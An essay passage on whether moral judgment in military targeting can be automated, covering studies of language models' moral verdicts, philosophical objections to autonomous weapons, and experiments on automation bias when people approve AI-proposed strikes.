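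Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested language models with small changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning. For instance, "he broke in to save the child" and "he broke in to seize the child" differ by a single word. The models' answers to the reworded items differed notably from people's, even when the model had been trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. The models also differed greatly from one another on new items. One would expect roughly these results if the models had learned which words tend to go with which verdicts but had a weaker grasp of what makes the acts right or wrong.

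Models can also change their answers when a question's meaning stays the same. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, first compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did when the better overall result conflicted with a moral rule.

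A second study, with 474 participants, varied the wording of the question. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reversed. People showed no such bias. An officer who asked such a model whether to go ahead with a strike, and then whether to call it off, might get a "no" both times. The results held up in a third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. By comparing versions of the models, the researchers traced the biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If that is correct, different training might remove them.

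In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven language models more than 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Each model tended to repeat its verdict when asked again, but the models often disagreed with one another, and their verdicts differed substantially from those of the forum's users. If two models give incompatible verdicts on the same quarrel, at least one has failed to learn the right function, even if it gives the same answer every time.

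Companies have since replaced the models in all these experiments, and newer ones may well do better on the same tests. The failures show that those models had not learned to judge as people do, but they don't rule out that another model could. They also suggest that high agreement with people on familiar cases is poor evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar ones, which are common in war.

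### How long the calculation takes

A machine also needs to reach its answer before the decision is due. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024), a paper included in Stenseke's doctoral thesis at Lund University, *How to build nice robots* (2025), examines how limited computing resources constrain ethical decisions. Stenseke analyses how the work of solving problems in consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics grows as the problems get larger. Most of them become hard to solve, for reasons that include the number of combinations to compare, uncertainty about results, and the need to predict how other people will react.

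The number of combinations alone can make a problem too large for a fast computer. Suppose headquarters wants to choose the best set from 40 possible strikes, and the value of each strike depends on which others go ahead. Destroying one bridge, for example, may be pointless unless the army also destroys the next. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sets, and a program that checked a million a second would need nearly 13 days to check them all. With 60 possible strikes, it would need more than 36,000 years.

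Rules often take less computation to apply than consequentialism does. A program can quickly check whether a building is on a list of hospitals. But a rule against causing civilian deaths requires predicting whether an action will kill civilians, which involves much of the uncertainty that makes consequentialism computationally demanding.

In rare cases no amount of time would be enough to work out the right choice. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a robot with two options, one of them clearly better. Which one depends on whether a certain computer program will ever stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer that question for every program. An officer in the robot's place would have no general method either. The three researchers admit that their case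 is artificial.

Results like these mostly concern perfect answers to the hardest versions of a problem. Finding the shortest delivery route can take impossibly long, but firms still plan routes every day because a fairly short one is good enough. A commander could also accept a fairly good plan, but somebody would have to decide how many more deaths than under the best plan are acceptable. People are subject to the same limits, so the difficulty of calculation is no reason to prefer them to machines. Stenseke advises developing moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the particular human practice in which they will work.

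### Five claims inside "reducible to a formula"

The claim that moral judgment can be reduced to a formula may mean any of five things: that a suitable function exists, that someone can state it, that a machine can learn it, that a computer can run it in time, or that people can check whether its answers are correct. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

**A function exists.** This follows almost at once if moral questions have right answers and those answers depend on the facts. It needs some care where values are hard to compare, because the correct output for some attacks may be that either choice is permissible. The facts may also have to include who is deciding. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that an ethical dilemma is always a problem for a particular person and not just for anyone in a similar situation. (He also thinks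 that relying on even an excellent moral adviser would be a caricature of moral reasoning, but that is an objection about how people reach an answer.)

Probably nobody can state a formula for morality as a whole, although neither McDowell nor Dancy has proved this. People can state rules for small areas. The rule about patients who refuse treatment fits in a sentence, provided a person has already scored the options, and so does a ban on bombing any building marked on a map as a hospital.

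None of the philosophical arguments rules out a machine learning moral judgment. Models have learned to reproduce common verdicts on ordinary cases, but tests with altered wording suggest that, at least up to 2025, they had learned something other than moral judgment that often gives the same answers.

**A computer can run it in time.** A trained model produces a verdict within seconds, so speed is not a problem for it. But finding the best of all possible plans can be impossible for any computer. Fast methods can then only approximate the best plan, and they have to be tested to find out how well they do so.

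The claim that **people can check a moral model** is the hardest to defend, because there is no answer key. Without a measure like a chess program's wins, the model's owner has to compare its judgments with people's. Sparrow points out that the history of slavery shows majorities can be badly wrong, and experts disagree widely about proportionality. Popularity is no better a test. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column, which shows that they liked the advice but not that it was right.

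Partial checks are still possible. If a model gives opposite answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and any answer that a massacre is acceptable is wrong whatever else is in dispute. Investigators can also check a verdict's factual inputs, such as who owned the phone in the invented strike, but they can't check whether deaths were weighed correctly against military advantage.

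## Deciding whether the right answer is enough

Suppose an army had a targeting program whose decisions matched those of an excellent officer in every case. It would have spared the man with the second-hand phone. Whenever it ordered a killing, the target really would be a fighter, and the harm to his neighbours would not be excessive. No such program exists, but imagining one lets us separate the objection that machines will kill the wrong people from the objection that something is missing even when they kill the right ones.

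### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the second complaint in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements back into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) took the book's subject to be the immorality of giving computers work that only people ought to do.

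Weizenbaum objected even though he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he thought of deciding as computation, which people can ultimately program. He thought of choosing as the product of judgment, which can take emotions into account and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. In the invented strike, people at headquarters chose the threshold of 80 and the limit of 5, and the program decides that 83 is above the threshold and 4 is within the limit.

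The distinction works well for a program like that one, but less well for the imagined program that always agrees with an excellent officer. That program would give the right verdict even where lives and military advantage are hard to compare, so any difference between choosing and what the program does can't be in the verdicts.

Weizenbaum had another argument that this does not refute. People learn what matters by growing up among other people, and a computer would have to learn it in some other way. However intelligent it became, he wrote, its intelligence would be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*). The computer scientist John McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He thought we should not yet give computers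 tasks that demand wisdom, because we did not know how to make them wise.

This argument needs another premise, because alien intelligence is often acceptable. A smoke alarm cannot understand what a fire would mean to the family asleep upstairs, but they are still glad to have it. Weizenbaum has to show that in judging or killing a person, understanding matters for its own sake and not only because it usually leads to better verdicts. He mostly relies on the reader to feel that it does.

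His remarks on the Vietnam War don't quite fill the gap. He wrote that officers who had no idea how their computers worked had in effect let the computers choose which hamlets to bomb and which areas to declare free-fire zones, where troops could shoot at anyone. He also described how Pentagon computers turned true reports of the secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones, which senior officials then believed. These serious charges concern bad answers and lies, so they would not apply to a program that was always right.

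Another of Weizenbaum's Vietnam stories involves no computer verdict. As the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel strongly enough to oppose it on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum blamed what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of treating every question as one about means. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he said that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" existing pressures. If he was right about the scientists, people can also lack the judgment he found missing in machines, so leaving a decision to people doesn't guarantee that they will exercise it.

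### Soldiers who kill lawfully for the wrong reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, say more exactly what a perfect targeting machine would lack. One of their objections is that morality isn't codifiable. The other is meant to hold even if it is, and goes roughly like this:

1. A soldier who kills ought to do so for the right reasons, such as that the man is taking part in an unjust attack and that killing him is necessary to stop it.
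2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states, such as a belief and a desire, or at least an attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. Machines of the foreseeable kind have no such states, so they act for no reasons at all.
4. A machine that selects and kills someone therefore falls short of what we ask of soldiers, even if it kills the right person.
5. So there is always a moral reason not to use one.

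Step 1 extends Augustine and Aquinas's view that a war is just only if those who wage it have a right intention. Purves and colleagues apply a similar requirement to individual killings in war, and support it with an invented example of two soldiers, both fighting on the just side.

The first is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see hurting them as a reason not to do something. He joins the army because he likes following orders, and he kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. The second is a racist who has always wanted to murder members of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he enlists, follows the rules of distinction and proportionality, and enjoys every death.

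Most people would find something wrong with both men, and would rather send a soldier who killed the same enemies but understood why it was justified. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. Armies already contain a few sociopaths because they are hard to screen out. But failing to screen out a few is different from a policy of sending them to war in large numbers, and the widespread use of autonomous weapons would be more like that policy.

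The example of the racist soldier shows less about machines than it seems to, because he has a vile reason for killing and a machine has none. An objection to killing for a bad reason may not apply to killing for no reason. The sociopath is a closer match to the machine, but people may dislike sending him because they wonder what he would do if his orders ran out or nobody was watching. We are asked to assume that he never breaks a rule, but that is hard to believe of such a man. The imagined program would be reliable, so this worry would not apply to it. Some unease probably remains, though less than the case first suggests.

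Step 3 may not hold for every future machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot that became more cautious when people blamed it for firing too readily would be doing at least part of what responding to reasons involves. Chatbots can already state reasons for their verdicts. Together, these abilities make it less obvious which machines can take something to be a reason, though neither ability shows that a machine does.

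Purves and colleagues concede that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for example if machines made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers do. They claim only that the objection never disappears. Its weight therefore matters a great deal, but they don't quantify it. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes a conscientious crew would wrongly kill 12 people and a machine would wrongly kill 9. Choosing the crew would mean accepting three more wrongful deaths so that someone carried out the other killings for the right reasons. That would be hard to explain to the families of those three people. If the number of wrongful deaths were the same either way, the objection could reasonably decide the matter.

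Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons on similar grounds, but they ask whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly rather than only counting deaths. A weapon would fail this test if it protected the army's own soldiers by exposing more civilians to danger. It could pass if it made civilians safer, even if it lacked motives.

### The reasons of the people who deploy the machine

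Bombs and mines have no reasons either, and few people object to them on that ground. Purves and colleagues reply that a bomb doesn't choose its victim. Somebody aimed it, and that person can have the right reasons. They accept the slightly odd consequence that a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, because only the more sophisticated mine would choose whom to kill. They still think the more sophisticated mine could be a moral improvement, since an ordinary mine kills anyone who steps on it.

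But if a machine acts for no reasons, it probably doesn't choose whom to kill in the sense that calls for reasons. It may just have a more complicated trigger. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that such machines "inherit their goals from us". It quotes George Lucas, a military ethicist, who holds that morality and legality belong to the whole system and not just to its mechanical parts. On this view, the relevant reasons are those of the people who designed, bought and switched on the weapon.

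Someone sympathetic to Purves and colleagues could answer that the commander of a sentry gun had a reason to guard the camp, but nobody had a reason to shoot the particular man it shot. That is also true of many attacks by people. An artillery crew shelling a trench knows only that anyone in it is probably an enemy soldier. The commander of a well-tested sentry gun might know the same about anyone it is likely to shoot.

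The person's reasons are more specific to the eventual victim in some cases than in others. A captain who sends an autonomous torpedo after submarines in waters that only enemy boats use has nearly as good a reason for each killing as if he had aimed the torpedo himself. A general who releases drones over a city for a month with orders to find fighters has decided very little about any of the people who will die. The argument from right reasons seems much stronger against the general than against the captain.

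### Sparrow on moral authority

Sparrow thinks the missing element has to do with the machine's life, not its reasons. In one example, Adam must decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma after a car accident. With treatment, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Without it, he will die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

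Sparrow contrasts Adam with two other people who act on advice. Brian uses an app to work out mortgage repayments, and Charles lets an engineer diagnose a fault in his car. If the advice is wrong, Brian and Charles can tell themselves that they made a sensible choice with the information they had, but Adam cannot. If he later regrets letting his father die, his remorse will be about his own decision, however good the app was.

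Sparrow has no objection to people asking one another for moral advice, but he thinks its weight depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father can stand behind what she tells Adam, because of the life she has led and because others can hold her to it. A sentence that would be banal on a tea towel might be profound coming from her. A machine has no life of this kind and cannot feel remorse, so according to Sparrow it can be neither wise nor foolish. Its advice is like advice in a book, which may help Adam understand his problem but has no authority over him.

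When Arkin's robot killed more civilians than it had predicted, its "guilt" number rose and it lost the use of its bombs. The killings did not ruin the robot's existence, as remorse can ruin a person's life. But people living nearby might care more that it could no longer bomb them, which a soldier's remorse would not guarantee.

Moral authority also seems to explain when a person should be moved by advice better than it explains whether the advice is correct. A glib young lieutenant who has never seen combat might be the only person to object that a strike would kill too many people. His superiors may have little reason to defer to him, but he could still be right. And if he points out a consideration they had missed, it doesn't matter who he is. Sparrow allows that a new way of framing a problem can come from anyone, and presumably it can come from a machine. His argument is therefore a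 good reason not to obey a moral machine, but people could still have reason to consider its advice.

### Being killed by something that cannot understand killing

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, base their objection on how machines would treat the people they kill. Asaro argues that human dignity requires people to make decisions about life and death. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. On this view, a person can know what it is to die and can hesitate or show mercy, but a machine grasps none of this and so treats its victim as a thing to be processed. Human Rights Watch makes a similar case based on the principle that everyone has inherent worth.

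Unlike an objection about errors, the objection about dignity applies even to killing enemy fighters whom the law allows an army to attack. One difficulty is that human soldiers also burn people alive and bury them under buildings from miles away, and it isn't clear that a victim of shelling dies with more dignity than someone shot by a sentry gun.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, take this comparison with long-distance, human-guided weapons seriously. They suggest that soldiers accept a kind of contract, in which each gives up the right not to be killed by enemy soldiers. Soldiers give up this right only to human beings, who can understand the value of a life. On their view, an army that sends a machine to kill a soldier breaks the contract.

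This explains why distance might not matter while a machine would. But soldiers have never signed such a contract, so its terms depend on what they could reasonably accept. A conscript might gladly accept machines if he knew they were less likely to shoot him while he was surrendering. The contract also doesn't cover civilians, who never gave up the right, so the man with the second-hand phone would have been wronged no matter who or what selected him.

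Most people choosing in advance would probably prefer the process less likely to kill them by mistake, whether or not it understood them. That doesn't quite refute the dignity argument, because people can prefer a process that it would still be wrong to use on them. An accused man might prefer a court that tossed a coin to one that was likely to convict him, but the coin toss would still wrong him. The coin ignores everything about his case, however, while the imagined program responds to every relevant fact about the people it targets. The program therefore lacks much of what makes the coin insulting, and a better machine reduces whatever part of the insult lies in carelessness.

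In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow himself accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but he still defends the intuition that something is ethically wrong with it. His view is perhaps the fairest statement of the dignity argument. The intuition is widespread and hard to dismiss, but hard to explain without bringing in errors or motives again.

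### MacIntosh's defence of automation

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that the ideals behind law give us reason to prefer machines. The rule of law is meant to have people live under principles applied impartially, but human officials are biased, weak-willed and prone to exhaustion, and they cannot work out everything their principles imply. The people writing the programs would be fallible too, but they could work at leisure rather than in a firefight, and colleagues, overseers and interest groups could check the result.

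One of his examples is a country tempted to arm one side in a civil war. It fears that its allies would use the weapons not just to win, but to oppress the other side and take revenge for past religious conflicts. Autonomous weapons that the country programmed itself might win the war without reprisals and so interrupt the cycle of revenge.

He also thinks people overestimate how much of morality a machine would need. Nobody in a legal system does every job. Police officers don't write laws, and an expert at gathering evidence needn't know how to select a jury. Likewise, a robot would need only enough morality for its own role. He imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations the parties propose, looks for past cases that support its pick, and tries another if it finds none. People who didn't know how it worked might find its verdicts acceptable, he says, because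 several answers are often defensible and law has never been more than good enough.

That example is less reassuring in war. If some reasonable weights for civilian deaths permit a strike and others forbid it, the machine would in effect decide at random whether the neighbours live. Human advisers who disagree produce a similar result, but each of them can at least explain their reasons to the family.

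MacIntosh's argument is strongest on bias in the moment, since hatred of the enemy needn't affect a program's decisions, but bias can still enter earlier. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, discusses algorithms that gave racist and sexist results while operating exactly as intended, because they reflected the information they were built from. The organisation argues that artificial intelligence can make discrimination less visible without making it less harmful. A careful review might catch such a bias in a written rule, but it is much harder to find in a learned function with billions of numbers, which a citizen cannot read or challenge as she could a statute. The rule of law normally includes that opportunity, so it supports automating published rules better than it supports using opaque models.

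MacIntosh comes closer to his opponents when he concedes that part of understanding law is knowing that people should sometimes break it, and that no further law settles every such case. A robot that obeyed blindly would therefore not fully understand law. Drawing on Immanuel Kant, he adds that robots could take part in some elements of law and morality only if they had ends of their own and were emotionally invested in achieving them. He thinks engineers might one day build such robots, but in the view of Purves and colleagues, present machines lack these qualities.

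### Which arguments reach decision-support systems

Most of these writers have autonomous weapons in mind, but armies more often use software that proposes targets for people to approve. Horowitz, a political scientist, separates munitions and weapons platforms from "operational systems", which would take over battle planning. He has asked what to think if the general were a machine and human soldiers carried out its orders to kill. MacIntosh answers that control by morality matters more than control by people, and that a machine general might provide more moral control. He imagines a program called WebGeneral, which would authorise or refuse a mission after platoon leaders answered its questions about the risks and the target's importance.

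The argument from right reasons doesn't apply directly to software that only proposes targets. If an officer reads a file on a man, believes he is about to attack a village and approves a strike to stop him, the officer acts for a good reason, whether software or a person produced the file. If the officer approves the strike only to clear his queue, he acts for a bad reason, and the killing has the same fault that Purves and colleagues find in killings by their sociopathic soldier.

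Sparrow's argument applies to decision-support systems, because Adam's app was one. He distinguishes facts from moral advice, and these systems can give both. An estimate that four people live next door is factual, like Brian's mortgage calculation, and an officer may rely on it if the method is sound. A message that the strike is proportionate is moral advice, like the advice to let Adam's father die. WebGeneral would give its answer with no experience of the deaths it authorised, and the platoon leader would still have made the decision himself.

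Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, instead distinguishes original decisions, which set the aims or rules, as a sport's governing body does, from derivative decisions, which apply them, as a referee does. She would let computers make derivative decisions as long as a person makes the original ones. Software could then compare a score with the threshold but not set the threshold. She admits that the distinction is often blurry, and it is especially so in targeting. A program that applies the rule "attack only fighters" also has to determine whether a policeman employed by an armed group counts as one. If nobody at headquarters has settled this, the program makes an original decision while appearing only to apply the rule.

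Weizenbaum's argument applies most plainly to decision support, since the Vietnam War computers he wrote about dropped no bombs. Officers entered the data, the machines produced lists of places to attack, and pilots flew the missions. *Crimes of Dispassion* recalls the philosopher Günther Anders's fear that people could be used "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they could not see and would not approve of if they could. A pilot or approving officer in that position is capable of understanding what it is to kill someone, but this makes no difference to the people in the listed places unless he has the time and information to use that capacity.

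## Checking whether the person who approves a strike still judges it

People usually answer worries about machine judgment by saying that a person approves every strike. If that person really judges the case, many objections to killing by machine are much weaker, because someone who understands what it is to kill has considered this killing and ordered it. But clicking "approve" leaves the same record whether the officer spent an hour on the file or barely read it.

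### What approval has to include

A person who approves a strike is judging it only if they would have answered differently had the facts been different. To do that, they need time, information from outside the system, some knowledge of how the system goes wrong, and real power to refuse.

The time an officer needs to judge a strike depends on what the officer has to find out. A minute may be plenty for a tank in plain view in an open field, but an hour may be too little to find out whether a man who carries a fighter's old phone is a fighter.

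The officer needs independent information because a file often contains only the records from which the program calculated its score. He can use those records to check that the program followed its own rules, but not to find out whether the records themselves are misleading. Separate sources can also all be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat, although he thinks that software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

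An officer who knows a system's typical errors knows what to look for. If most of its mistakes come from phones that have changed hands, he can check for a sudden change in the numbers a phone calls. He also needs to know what share of people with a given score turn out to be fighters.

An officer can have the formal power to refuse a strike but little freedom to use it. Approving is easier if the officer must justify refusals in writing but not approvals, or if the commander wants fifty targets by evening. An organisation's habits can have a similar effect. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, mention two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after Patriot air-defence missile systems failed to tell friend from foe. People and machines both made mistakes, and an established practice of using the automated settings by default made the accidents more likely.

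### What a weak review leaves on the list

Suppose a program lists 1,000 people as fighters and 100 of them are civilians. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors removes 30 civilians from the list and leaves 70 on it. If each strike also kills four civilian neighbours, the strikes on those 70 people will kill 350 civilians and no fighters.

The number of errors caught is not enough to show that the reviewer is judging anything:

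| Reviewer | Fighters left on the list | Civilians left on the list | Civilians as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of errors and rejects no fighters | 900 | 70 | 7.2% |
| Rejects 30% of files at random | 630 | 70 | 10% |

The random reviewer removes as many civilians as the careful one but leaves a list no more accurate than before. To judge the files, a reviewer has to reject wrong names at a higher rate than right ones.

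A second reviewer who also caught 30% of errors would reduce the 70 missed errors to 49 if the two reviewers tended to miss different ones. But two officers who read the same misleading file will probably miss the same errors.

Improving the program may also make the review worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes earlier research in which people followed wrong advice more often when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the program's errors fell from 100 to 50, but the reviewer came to trust it and caught only 10% of them, the list would contain 45 civilians. That is better than 70, but the review would have removed only five people, so the program would have determined the outcome for nearly everyone on the list.

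An army could test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to the queue. The approval rate alone would be a poor measure of their performance, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 900 of the 1,000 names.

### People who gave way to a random robot

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested for a similar tendency in a simulated drone war. After reminding participants that mistakes could kill children, the researchers showed them eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its view, and participants answered again and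 decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot agreed or disagreed at random, but the participants didn't know this. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 people, and the second was online with 423:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
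| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final answers were right less than half the time. Their first answers were right about two times in three, so reversing them on random advice usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The robot's agreement was random too, but it raised the confidence of people who kept their answers by about 16 points out of 100. The robot's appearance made little difference. With a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, people still reversed theirs 65.1% of the time.

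The participants may have been acting reasonably. They were only slightly more than 50% confident on average, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they couldn't find out how many it made or look at the images again. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people lack independent information and don't know a system's error rate, as is the case for many officers who approve strikes.

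Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study had to commit to an answer before seeing the robot's advice, and most still deferred to the robot, so committing first is probably not enough by itself.

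### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail, then did this in ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They were told the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst.

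People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. A short training course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting errors. However, the percentages cover good advice as well as bad, and people should change a wrong answer when the advice is good.

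### Experiments with military cadets

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

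The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to whether an adviser had been extensively tested. The researchers think the cadets' training may explain the results, but they can't show that it does. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Cadets also aren't experienced officers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure is probably too high. They count everyone who didn't switch as having rejected the advice, and they analysed about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so the figure seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start. Ignoring good advice can be deadly, though. By their account, the combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew shot it down.

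Another experiment, reported in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), concerned moral choices. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to doing the reverse. After they had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

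The recommendations contained no new facts, so they changed how the cadets weighed the lives, or at least which answer they were willing to give. There was no comparison group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. The robot and the human adviser had almost the same effect, which suggests the problem isn't limited to machines. But one program could send the same recommendation to every officer in an army, whereas a human adviser influences only the officers he works with.

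### Feeling responsible when there is only one option

People may also feel less responsible when a system narrows their choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI blocked some of these as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

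People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to causing it. They had made faster and more accurate decisions in the earlier rounds, because the AI always left the correct action available. Having two actions rather than six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

An approving officer also has one proposal to accept or reject. His choice is more substantial in one respect, because refusing a strike keeps the man alive, whereas rejecting every action could not save the drone. Participants very rarely rejected every action.

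The study measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this gap by adding "pseudo-choices", options that make no real difference. An officer who could choose which of two bombs to drop on a man targeted by mistake might feel that he had made the decision, even though either bomb would kill the man.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

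These percentages should not be read as error rates for real targeting teams. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to military procedures, and most participants in these experiments had no relevant expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. Of the studies it collected, nine found the bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task.

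That is a reason to expect trained officers to do better, as the cadets did. But experts do better partly because they can learn from their mistakes, which officers can't do if the army records everyone it kills as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues add that procedures could require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure would act on the system's bad advice even if he had no automation bias.

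### The officer with 40 seconds

The officer in the invented strike approved the file in 40 seconds, which is long enough to read a name, a score of 83 and an estimate of 4 deaths, but not to follow up a doubt about any of them. An officer in Gaza described taking about 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the first reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

He also had nothing independent to check them against, because the file repeated the programs' output. With ten minutes and the phone's history, he might have noticed that its owner had stopped calling one set of people and started calling another.

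The officer probably did not understand the system's errors, because someone who knew that 43% of the people with scores between 80 and 90 were civilians would be unlikely to approve a strike on the score alone.

Whether he could have refused depends on facts about his headquarters that the file wouldn't contain, such as what happened to the last officer who turned down several targets in one night. Even if he was free to refuse, nothing in front of him gave him a reason to. He would have approved the same file if the man had been a fighter, so he authorised the strike without judging the most important fact, which was whether the man was one.

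### The moral crumple zone

When a person approves a strike without judging it, his name is still on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for the failure of a complex automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash.

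One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control without some of the usual automatic protections. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled.

The design made the mistake harder to correct. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel the other moving his stick the opposite way. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

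Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made serious errors. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying by hand. The French investigators described several causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish argues that the aviation industry treats automation as safer than people until something goes wrong, and then expects people to take over at the worst moment.

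Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators had no way of seeing the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An approving officer is more likely to become a crumple zone, because his approval makes it look as though he could have seen the mistake. The army may also find it easier to say that one officer was careless than that a quarter of its list was wrong.

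Ramos, by contrast, told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He knew his men, had heard their reports and was free to hold fire, which gave him a control over the decision that a signature alone would not have given him.

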